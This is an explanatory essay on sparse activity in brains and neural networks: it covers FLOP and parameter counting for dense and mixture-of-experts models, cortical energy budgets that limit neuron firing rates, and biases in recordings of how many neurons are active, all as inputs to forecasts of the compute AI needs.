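# Sparse activity in brains and neural networks, and what it means for forecasts of the compute AI needs

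## What sparsity is and why it matters when compute is counted

A network is sparse when most of its parts are zero, silent or missing. Brains are sparse in that most neurons send no signal at any given moment. Artificial neural networks can be sparse too, and many of the largest AI models use only a few per cent of their stored numbers to process each word. Sparsity makes it harder to say how much computing power a task takes, because a silent part may add nothing to the total or add as much as an active one, depending on the machine and the counting method. Some forecasts of AI progress use the brain to estimate how much computation a capable machine needs, so their results depend on how they count silent neurons.

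### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the standard account of how neurons communicate. Branches called dendrites receive signals from other cells, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the neuron produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike, or action potential. The spike travels down a long fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that change in a single number, the synaptic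 weight.

The human brain has around 100 billion neurons, and most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. One spike therefore has thousands of small effects, while in this simple account a neuron that doesn't spike has none. The account leaves out the chemicals that neurons exchange and that diffuse widely, the current that some neurons pass directly to each other, and the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may also take part in its computation.

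Artificial networks borrow the outline and drop the biology. In place of a neuron there is a unit, which holds a number called its activation, and in place of a synapse there is a connection with a weight, also a number. Units sit in layers. To work out a unit's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, use the example of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

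ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU unit has an activation of exactly zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. It then contributes nothing to the next layer, so it is the closest equivalent in an artificial network to a neuron that does not fire.

A spike only loosely resembles an activation. A spike either happens or does not, while an activation can take many values, so researchers sometimes compare an activation to a neuron's firing rate over some interval instead of to a single spike. This difference affects the count of operations. Multiplying a weight by a graded activation and adding the result to a running total takes two operations. When the input is a spike, as Carlsmith points out, the "multiplication" is only ever by 0 or 1, so one addition is enough.

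### FLOP, parameters and the factor of six

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, which measures speed rather than the amount of work. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOP. A layer that connects N inputs to M outputs has N × M weights, so it takes 2 × N × M FLOP each time it runs. Epoch AI does not adjust these counts for how many digits of precision the numbers have.

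The weights and a few other learned numbers are the model's parameters. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Training sets the parameters. The model first makes a prediction, in what is called the forward pass, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the loss, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Inference means using the finished model, and it needs only forward passes.

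For a language model there is a short formula for the cost of training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made it standard to estimate training compute as six FLOP per parameter per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the six step by step. In the forward pass, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass adds four, because it requires two more matrix products of the same size. One gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and the other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which is used to repeat the calculation for the layer before. Inference takes only two FLOP per parameter per token because it has no backward pass.

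The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which a model looks up rather than multiplies by. They also left out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models) relates each token to others in the text. That part grows with the length of the text and hardly matters for short texts. A model's width is the number of values that represent each token inside it. According to How To Scale Your Model, the omitted part of attention equals the rest of the computation only when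 the number of tokens in the text is about eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of around 8,000.

### Why sparse models need a different parameter count

The European Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters and is meant only for dense models. Dense computation performs every multiplication in a matrix, including those by zero, and a dense model uses every parameter on every token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), by contrast, a layer consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all the learned numbers it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token.

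Only active parameters belong in the formula, because each FLOP in the derivation is an operation that a chip performs on a parameter. If the router doesn't select an expert for a token, the chip does no multiplications with that expert's weights in the forward pass. The prediction for that token doesn't depend on those weights, so the backward pass computes no gradients for them either. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, therefore count 6 × active parameters × tokens for training and 2 × active parameters × tokens for inference. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) calls the same rule a widely adopted heuristic.

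Finding the number of active parameters takes a little care, because the experts replace only one part of the model, its feed-forward layers. The attention layers run for every token, and so does the final layer that turns the model's internal values into a choice of word. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) writes the count as

active parameters = attention parameters + (feed-forward parameters ÷ s) + output-layer parameters

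where s is the number of experts divided by the number chosen for each token.

Compute estimates for a sparse model depend heavily on whether they count its total or active parameters. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. At 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, the active count gives about 10¹¹ FLOP per token and the total gives 2.4 × 10¹², about 23 times as much. The total still matters for memory, since the machine has to store every expert in case the router picks it.

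The same model has two correct sparsity figures. For a given token, it leaves 95.7% of its parameters unused and 98% of its selectable experts unused, since it picks 10 of 512. The parameter figure is lower because the attention layers and a shared expert always run. Papers report either figure as the model's "sparsity", so readers need to know whether it is a share of parameters or of selectable experts.

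### Where the zeros are

Weight sparsity is the share of possible connections that are absent or set to zero for every input. Engineers can produce it by pruning, which means training a network and then deleting the connections that contribute least. Activation sparsity is the share of units that are zero or silent for a given input or in a given time window, and it changes from one input to the next. Hoefler and colleagues call this kind of sparsity ephemeral.

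*Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines static and dynamic sparsity by giving each operation in a network a switch, set to 1 if the operation is performed and 0 if it is skipped. Sparsity is static if the switches stay the same for every input, as they do after pruning. It is dynamic if the network sets them based on the current input or its memory of earlier inputs. An operation can be as small as one multiplication or as large as a whole sub-network, so a silent ReLU unit and an unselected expert are both examples of dynamic sparsity.

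Expert routing and ReLU sparsity differ in how much computation they skip at a time and in when it becomes clear what can be skipped. A router selects experts before any of them runs, and one selection skips millions of multiplications together. A ReLU unit turns out to be zero only after the computer has added up its inputs, so the zero saves computation only in the next layer. The two kinds of sparsity can also occur together. Park and colleagues found that many units inside a selected expert contribute almost nothing for a given token.

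For brains, sparsity also depends on the time window used to measure it. If a neuron fires once in a second and activity is measured in one-millisecond windows, the neuron is silent in 999 of 1,000 windows, so its activity is 99.9% sparse. If the window is one second, the same neuron counts as active. Zhou and colleagues use one millisecond because that is roughly how fast a receiving cell responds to a spike. This is a sensible choice, but a different window would give a different figure, so a percentage for the brain's sparsity is incomplete unless the window is stated.

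### A worked example: 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs

A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and every input connected to every output has a million weights. Running it densely takes a million multiplications, or about two million FLOP counting the additions.

If only 5% of the inputs are non-zero, that leaves 50 inputs with 1,000 connections each, so the layer needs 50,000 multiplications. The other 950,000 would all give zero.

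Using the full set of inputs but removing 95% of the weights also gives a count of 50,000, because 50,000 weights are left and each is used once. The count would be the same if the million weights formed 20 equal experts and a router selected one of them, if we ignore the router's small calculation.

These cases have equal counts but need different amounts of storage. After pruning, the machine can permanently discard 950,000 weights and store only the other 50,000 and their positions. With silent inputs or unselected experts, it has to keep all one million weights, because the next input may need a different 5%.

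Suppose finally that 5% of the inputs and 5% of the weights are non-zero, and that the two sets of zeros are independent. Each of the 50 active inputs then has an average of 50 non-zero weights, so the layer needs about 2,500 multiplications, 1/400 of the dense count. *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (2024) gives the general rule that the fraction of operations remaining is the fraction of active inputs times the fraction of non-zero weights.

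The figure of 2,500 multiplications depends on the zeros in the weights and the zeros in the activations falling independently. If all 50,000 surviving weights were on the 50 active inputs, the layer would still need 50,000 multiplications, and the second kind of sparsity would save nothing. If none of them were, the layer would need no multiplications. Training shapes both the weights and the activations, so their zeros may not fall independently, and 2,500 is best read as a reference point between those extremes.

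These counts include only the necessary multiplications, but a real chip may perform the unnecessary ones too. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) reports that removing 95% of a network's weights typically made it less than four times faster on ordinary processors, compared with the twenty times expected from the count alone.

Published compute figures count some of these zeros but not others. The formula with active parameters leaves out unselected experts, but it fully counts multiplications by silent units because it does not include activations. A second common method, which the European Commission also accepts, multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This method counts a multiplication by zero whenever the chip spent time on it.

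### The counting problem in forecasts

A forecaster who compares the brain's compute with a machine's may be counting zeros differently for each. The most common way to estimate the brain's compute is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses and allow a fixed number of FLOP for each one. This allows nothing for a synapse where no spike arrives, which Carlsmith calls the sparse-FLOPs assumption. He notes that present-day networks do waste compute on zeros, but regards this as an engineering challenge more than a fundamental feature of how the brain performs its tasks. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. The figure for a dense network also includes all its multiplications by zero. For the layer above, the forecaster could be comparing 2,500 with a million for the same calculation.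 If the brain estimate leaves out zeros that the machine has to multiply by, it understates the compute the machine needs, and if it includes zeros that the machine can skip, it overstates that compute. Both conclusions assume that the machine copies the brain's arrangement of units and connections. An AI system that does the same task in some other way may need more operations than either count, or fewer.

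## How the brain's energy supply limits firing

Estimating the brain's compute by counting spikes requires an average firing rate, which the brain's energy supply limits. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy. Its consumption barely changes with what it is doing. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, reports that a task often raises energy use by less than 5% of the resting level, and 5% is also the figure from a review of brain-imaging research described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* If the supply is nearly constant and the energy per spike is known, dividing the supply by the energy per spike gives the number of spikes the brain can sustain.

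### What a spike costs

A resting neuron holds less sodium and more potassium than the fluid around it. During a spike, sodium ions flow in, and potassium ions then flow out and bring the voltage back down. These flows need no energy from the cell, because the ions move down existing concentration differences. The cell uses energy afterwards, when a protein called the sodium-potassium pump moves the ions back. Each pump cycle pushes three sodium ions out, pulls two potassium ions in, and uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier (Karbowski, 2014, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*). A single spike hardly changes the concentrations, but the pump is slow, so a rapid burst of spikes can change them noticeably.

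In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) calculated how much ATP a rodent neuron uses per spike. At least 2.88 × 10⁸ sodium ions must enter to change the voltage along the whole neuron. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this minimum by four, to 11.5 × 10⁸ ions, because sodium and potassium channels are open at the same time for part of the spike, and some of the incoming sodium cancels outgoing potassium. At three ions per ATP, pumping the sodium out takes 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP molecules. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, quotes this calculation in *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015).

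This figure covers only sending the spike through the neuron that fires. At the synapses, the neuron releases a chemical called a transmitter, usually glutamate, which lets sodium into the receiving cells. Those cells also have to use energy to pump the sodium out. Releasing and recycling the glutamate takes less energy.

### The energy budget of rat cortex

Attwell and Laughlin added up these energy demands for grey matter, the tissue that contains the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses, assuming that neurons fire four spikes per second on average. Spikes used 47% of the signalling energy, the effects of glutamate on receiving cells 34%, resting potentials 13% and glutamate recycling 3%. A resting potential is the voltage a neuron maintains while silent, which takes energy because ions constantly leak through the membrane. The percentages exclude housekeeping, such as making proteins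 and moving materials around the cell.

Everything in this budget except the resting potentials grows with the firing rate. Of the total of 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute, 87%, or about 26, went to firing at four spikes per second, so each extra spike per second would add about 6.5. At eight spikes per second, signalling alone would need about 56 micromoles. Measurements put the total energy use of rat grey matter at between 33 and 50, so an average of eight would take too much energy even if none went to housekeeping.

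The calculation takes the firing rate as an input and is used to check whether the resulting energy use is plausible. It therefore shows that a rat brain's energy supply can support about four spikes per second per neuron, but it is not independent evidence that the neurons fire at that rate.

### Lennie's estimate for human cortex

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated the firing rate from the energy used by the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Lennie took the cortex to have an area of 190,000 mm² and a thickness of 2.5 mm, which gives a mass of about 475 grams. Each gram uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, so the whole cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.

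Most of this energy is used for purposes other than spiking. Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump cut energy use by about half, so pumping uses 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. Maintaining resting potentials in neurons and in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of that. The remainder, which Lennie gives as 3.9 × 10²⁰, is available to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause.

Lennie estimated the energy used by one spike in human cortex by scaling up Attwell and Laughlin's rodent figures. Human cortex has 7 × 10⁸ synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or 17,500 synapses per neuron. Lennie assumed that half of these synapses fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Human axons and dendrites are also about 2.5 times as long as a rodent's. By this estimate, a spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About half of this energy is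 used for currents in the receiving cells, 39% for carrying the spike through the neuron, and 9% for releasing and recycling transmitter.

With 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex, the average rate is

3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP per minute ÷ (60 seconds × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP per spike) ≈ 0.14 spikes per second

Lennie's published answer is 0.16, because the final division uses 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per spike. AI Impacts calls this a small error, but Lennie's breakdown suggests it is correct. The 3.9 × 10²⁰ covers only the sodium-potassium pump, while 9% of the 2.4 × 10⁹ is used to release and recycle transmitter, which Lennie accounts for separately. Subtracting that 9% leaves 2.2 × 10⁹, the right figure to divide into the pump's total.

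A rate of 0.16 spikes per second is about one spike every six seconds. Neurons engaged in a task fire much faster, so Lennie also estimated how many could do so at once. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, the energy budget lets one neuron in 312 fire at that rate, provided that all the others are silent.

Lennie allowed for a higher rate in busy regions. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% between darkness and rich visual input, enough to support an average of 0.80 spikes per second if neurons were otherwise silent. Later measurements suggest that usable energy increases less. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, cite an increase in ATP production of only 12–17% during visual stimulation. This may be because cells do not fully oxidise all the extra glucose, and a molecule that goes through only the first stage of breakdown yields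 two ATP instead of about 30. If each spike uses as much energy as Lennie estimated, the extra ATP would support only 0.15 to 0.2 more spikes per second.

The estimate for the whole cortex is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The energy available for spiking is the small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a great deal. Estimates of the pump's share of energy range from 40% to 60%. The sustainable rate is 0.02 spikes per second at 40% and 0.30 at 60%, a difference of about 15 times. Lennie nevertheless concluded that no single uncertainty has a large effect, which is true in the sense that none brings the rate near 10 spikes per second.

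### Cheaper spikes and a larger share for synapses

The factor of four in Attwell and Laughlin's calculation came from the giant axon of the squid, where the sodium and potassium currents overlap heavily. The neuroscientist Michael Häusser compared this overlap to pressing the accelerator and the brake together (*Neurons don't waste energy*, The Scientist). Mammalian neurons turned out to waste much less energy. In *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009) measured the currents in axons from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. Sodium channels had largely closed before the potassium current built up, so each spike used only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum energy.

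Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the rat budget with a factor of 1.24, which other researchers had measured in the pyramidal cells that make up most of the cortex. This cut the cost of carrying spikes by 69% and the total signalling energy by 32%, to 20.4 micromoles per gram per minute. The change in the shares looks like this:

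| Use of signalling energy | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in receiving cells | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 9% |

Synaptic currents in receiving cells use about 10 micromoles in both budgets, and their share rose because the total fell. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) attributes even more of the cortex's energy use to synapses, often close to 90%.

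The same correction applies to Lennie's calculation, which also uses the squid factor. Carrying the spike accounts for 9.2 × 10⁸ of the 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP used per spike. Cutting that part by 69% lowers the total to about 1.6 × 10⁹ and raises the firing rate the energy supply can sustain from 0.16 to 0.22 spikes per second. Even if carrying the spike took no energy, the rate would reach only 0.27, because the currents at the synapses would still use as much as before.

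Zhou and Yu (2018), in *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, reject Lennie's conclusion that fewer than 1% of neurons can be strongly active at once, because it used figures for the energy per spike from cold-blooded animals. They are right about the figures, but correcting them doesn't overturn the conclusion. At an average of 0.22 spikes per second, only about one neuron in 230, or 0.4%, can fire at 50 spikes per second at once.

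The amount of energy available for spiking affects the estimated firing rate more than the squid factor does. The table below combines Lennie's alternative assumptions with the lower estimate of energy per spike. All figures are average spikes per neuron per second.

| Assumption | Lennie's spike cost | With cheaper spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Lennie's central values | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Pump uses 40% of cortical energy | 0.02 | 0.03 |
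| Pump uses 60% of cortical energy | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Glucose use at the top of the measured range | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Several favourable values at once | 0.94 | about 1.5 |
| All cortical energy goes on spikes and their effects | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The row with several favourable values uses Lennie's most generous combination, which includes synapses that fail three times out of four. Synapses then use so little energy that carrying the spike accounts for about half the total, so the correction changes this row more than the others. The last row is impossible for a living brain because it leaves no energy for resting potentials or housekeeping.

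Other work also suggests that the upper rows are too low. Raichle reports that a range of studies attribute 60–80% of the brain's energy use to signalling driven by spikes, compared with roughly an eighth of cortical energy in Lennie's budget. In human cortex, 60–80% would support between 1.0 and 1.4 spikes per neuron per second, using the lower estimate of energy per spike. Raichle is cautious about that share, however, because most of the cortex's ongoing electrical activity consists of voltage changes too small to trigger a spike, and rebuilding cells' proteins may take more energy than the budgets assume.

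Scaling from rats to humans is another weak point. Lennie assumed that human neurons are larger than rat neurons and need more energy to run, and attributed the lower energy use per gram of human cortex to less firing. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and did not increase with neuron size. These results suggest that a gram of human brain uses less energy mainly because it contains fewer neurons. If human neurons needed the same energy to run as rat neurons, Lennie's method would give more than one spike per second. The total number of neurons matters much less. Herculano-Houzel estimates that human cortex has 16 billion, compared with Lennie's 19 billion, but even halving Lennie's figure raises the rate only to 0.23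 spikes per second.

An average between about 0.2 and somewhat over one spike per second is therefore easier to defend than 0.16. AI Impacts also concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

These limits apply to the cerebral cortex, but energy restricts firing much less in most of the brain's neurons. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and most of those are tiny granule cells. Howarth and colleagues estimate that resting potentials take 54% of signalling energy in the rat's cerebellar cortex, compared with 20% in the cerebral cortex. Doubling the granule cells' firing rate from three to six spikes per second would raise signalling energy in the cerebellar cortex by only 17%.

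### Why expensive spikes favour sparse codes

An energy budget limits the total number of spikes. A related question is what fraction of neurons should be active to represent the most information per unit of energy. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, showed that the codes with the greatest capacity are not, in general, the most energy-efficient.

The simplest version has units that are either active or silent in a given time window. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, it carries

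H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is largest at p = 50%, where each unit carries one bit. A unit that is almost always silent carries less, because its state is easy to guess. Now let a silent unit cost 1 and an active unit cost r. The average cost per unit is 1 + (r − 1)p, so the quantity to maximise is

H(p) ÷ [1 + (r − 1)p]

Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling terms leaves a short condition for the best p:

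p = (1 − p)ʳ

If an active neuron uses no more energy than a silent one, r = 1 and the best p is 50%. The best p falls to about 16.5% when r = 10 and about 3.3% when r = 100.

Low activity saves energy but requires more neurons. At r = 100, a unit that is active 3.3% of the time carries about 0.21 bits, so matching the capacity of a population that is half active takes nearly five times as many units. The larger population still uses only about 40% as much energy. With 1% or 10% of units active, the code still gets more than 80% of the maximum bits per unit of energy, so the argument supports low activity but not an exact level.

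Lennie applied the argument to human cortex. Ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential over the same period, which gives an optimum of about 3% of neurons active together. With the lower energy per spike, the optimum rises only slightly, to about 3.6%. A similar model from Attwell and Laughlin, for groups of neurons that must represent 100 to 1,000 distinct things, gives 1–4% with Lennie's energy figures. Using their own figures for rodents, Attwell and Laughlin predicted that no more than 15% of neurons would be active together.

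The cortex doesn't have enough energy to sustain these percentages throughout. If 3% of its neurons fired at 50 spikes per second, the average would be 1.5 spikes per second, several times Lennie's limit. Lennie concluded that less than a tenth of the cortex could work at this level at any one time, and suggested that attention may exist to direct energy to the regions that need it.

The result depends on several assumptions. Real neurons are not independent, and when they tend to fire together, their joint activity carries less information than the formula allows. The formula also assumes that the rest of the brain can distinguish every pattern of activity without noise, and that adding a neuron requires nothing beyond the energy to keep it silent. Lennie's ratio counts only the energy that maintains a silent neuron's resting potential. If the neuron's share of housekeeping and glial energy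 is also included, r falls to about 46 and the best p rises to about 6%.

Levy and Baxter extended the argument to neurons with graded output, which should again fire less if firing takes more energy. Similarly, the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey says in Quanta Magazine's report that a neuron could transmit the most information at about 250 spikes per second, but gets the most information per ATP at fewer than 10.

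### The cost of sending signals

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) separates computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, from communication, which includes sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter. Levy and Calvert estimate that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 of the roughly 20 watts that the brain receives as glucose, and that long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.

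This ratio isn't directly comparable with the shares in Howarth and colleagues' budget, which describes rat grey matter and divides the energy differently. In both, though, generating spikes takes a small part of the energy used for signalling. Once a neuron fires, it has to carry the signal along a great length of axon and deliver it to thousands of synapses. Computer chips have a similar imbalance, since fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

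Energy use is a poor guide to how much computation a neuron performs. The energy used in axons may move a signal without transforming it, while combining inputs in the dendrites takes little energy and could be mathematically simple or complicated. The energy budget limits how many spikes arrive at synapses, but estimating how many FLOP to allow for each arrival requires other evidence.

### Low firing and good computation

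The energy limit explains why cortical neurons fire rarely, but it doesn't mean that rare firing is the best way to compute. In Levy and Baxter's argument, sparse firing is better only because active neurons use more energy than silent ones. If energy were unlimited, the code with the greatest capacity would have half of the same neurons active. A machine that uses as much energy on a silent unit as on an active one corresponds to r = 1, so its designer has no reason, on this argument, to prefer sparse activity.

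Sparse activity may have advantages besides saving energy. Zhou and Yu describe simulations of the brain's smell circuits in which sparser responses were also less correlated, so neurons duplicated less of each other's information. That would be useful however much energy a spike used, but it needs separate evidence. The brain's average firing rate would look much the same whether limited energy or the advantages of sparse codes led it to fire sparsely.

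The average also doesn't specify how spikes are distributed among neurons. At 0.22 spikes per second, every neuron could fire once every four or five seconds, or one in 230 could fire at 50 per second while the rest stayed silent. By Lennie's calculation, both patterns use the same amount of energy. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) cites more recent metabolic findings that a few neurons firing rapidly use far less energy than a larger number firing slowly, which would favour concentrating spikes in a small share of neurons.

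## What recordings show about how many neurons are active

Researchers record from individual cells to find out how spikes are distributed among neurons. Most recording methods detect busy neurons more easily than quiet ones, so a simple average of the recorded firing rates tends to be too high.

### How researchers record spikes

Until around 2010, most experimenters used a single metal microelectrode, which detects the voltage changes that spikes cause in the fluid outside neurons. They advanced it slowly through the cortex until they found a neuron that was spiking. Levenstein and Okun (2022) point out in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* that this procedure favours fast-firing neurons, because the experimenter passes by any neuron that happens to be quiet.

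An electrode outside the cells usually picks up several neurons, and software then has to group the spikes by shape and assign each group to one neuron. Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues tested this step in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* (2012), using 95 simulated recordings of 2 to 20 neurons each. Three experts sorted the spikes without knowing the right answer. They correctly identified about eight to ten neurons at most, even when there were 20. In the crowded simulations, they missed about 80% of the neurons that fired less than once every two seconds but only about 50% of the faster ones, so a fast neuron was about 2.5 times as likely as a slow one to appear in the results.

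Recording from a single cell with a glass pipette avoids the sorting problem. In cell-attached recording the pipette touches the membrane from outside, while in whole-cell recording it breaks through and measures the voltage inside. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, chose the cell-attached method because it selects neurons by whether the pipette can attach to them, whatever their firing rate. Cell-attached recording yields few neurons, however, and according to Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014), in *The log-dynamic brain*, the experimenter often can't tell what type they are. They add that whole-cell recording may change how the neuron fires.

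Calcium imaging uses an indicator that changes brightness when calcium enters a cell, which happens when the cell spikes. The microscope shows silent neurons as well as active ones, so the experimenter knows how many neurons are in the sample. But Levenstein and Okun note that the indicators in use do not resolve single spikes, which makes low firing rates hard to measure.

Neuropixels probes have largely replaced single electrodes. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, describes them as dense arrays of electrodes on silicon that record large populations while separating individual neurons. Experimenters insert them without searching for active cells, which removes one source of bias, though the spikes still need sorting. Levenstein and Okun compared Neuropixels data from the visual cortex of mice with cell-attached data from barrel cortex, which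 handles touch from the whiskers. The slower half of the neurons fired 8.7% of the spikes in the Neuropixels data and 4.1% in the cell-attached data. Differences between the two areas may explain some of the gap, but a gap in this direction would also appear if the Neuropixels recordings missed slow neurons.

### The argument that most neurons are silent

A metal electrode can isolate neurons up to about 50 micrometres away. Pedreira and colleagues report a density of 300,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the rat hippocampus, so a sphere of that radius contains about 157 neurons. Researchers typically identify six or fewer of them. Shoham and colleagues argued that the rest fire too rarely for the electrode to detect, and estimated that at least 90% of neurons are silent.

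AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) quotes this estimate and concludes that many published firing rates are about ten times too high. Recordings from cats and macaques gave averages of 3 to 18 spikes per second, which AI Impacts divides by ten to get 0.3 to 1.8. The result agrees well with the rate that the energy supply allows, but only because of this division.

Cell-attached recordings don't support such a large correction. For *Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice*, O'Connor, Peron and colleagues (2010) recorded neurons in mice that were locating an object with their whiskers, and selected the neurons independently of their spiking. Firing rates ranged from zero to more than 60 spikes per second. Only 14 of 106 neurons, or 13%, fired less than once every 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun conclude that the brain's supposed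 "dark matter" is mostly neurons that fire slowly.

Their figures also give a rough correction for Neuropixels data. Anatomical estimates suggest that the probes should detect about twice as many neurons as researchers isolate. The recordings also contain spikes that software can't assign to any one neuron, typically 20–50% as many as the assigned spikes. If all of these come from the neurons that weren't isolated, the true average firing rate is 60–75% of the recorded one (1.2 ÷ 2 to 1.5 ÷ 2). Older recordings probably need a larger correction, because the experimenters searched for active cells.

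Whether a neuron counts as silent also depends on the experiment. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2019), in *Silent Neurons*, was unconvinced by a claim that most neurons never fire, because a neuron that responds to no stimulus in one experiment may respond to one that wasn't tried. The silent share also varies widely within the brain. In the rat's entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex, *Deep layer neurons in the rat medial entorhinal cortex fire sparsely* reports that 14 of 26 neurons in layer 5 were silent, compared with 1 of 14 in layer 2.

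### A few neurons fire most of the spikes

Buzsáki and Mizuseki report that the average firing rates of individual cortical neurons span at least four orders of magnitude. On an ordinary scale, most rates fall near zero and a few form a long tail to the right. On a logarithmic scale, the rates roughly follow a bell curve, so their distribution is approximately lognormal. The pattern appears in rats, monkeys and humans, and the human data include 917 neurons from several cortical areas of patients.

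A few very active neurons can raise the mean firing rate well above the median. Hromádka and colleagues measured a median of 2.8 spikes per second and a mean of 4.9 in the auditory cortex of awake rats when no sound was playing. About 16% of the neurons fired half of all the spikes. The median describes a typical neuron better, but anyone counting the operations in a brain needs the total number of spikes per second, which is the mean rate times the number of neurons. In these recordings, using the median instead would leave out 43% of the spikes.

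Levenstein and Okun find that a gamma distribution, which allows for more very slow neurons, fits firing rates better than a lognormal. From the barrel cortex data, they estimate that about 15% of neurons in a column of mouse sensory cortex are silent, 25% fire between 0.01 and 1 times per second, and 25% fire more than 10 times per second. The remaining neurons, roughly a third, fire between 1 and 10 times per second. Their fitted curve for the neurons that aren't silent has a mean of about 8.5 spikes per second and a median of about 2.9. Including the silent neurons lowers the mean to about 7.

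That rate is far above the roughly 0.2 to 1 spikes per second that the energy supply of human cortex seems to allow, and above the four per second in the rat energy budget. The figures can all be right, because the recordings come from one busy area of a mouse's brain during a task that uses it, and human cortex uses less energy per gram than rodent cortex. But the gap is a good reason not to apply a rate from rodent sensory cortex to the whole human brain.

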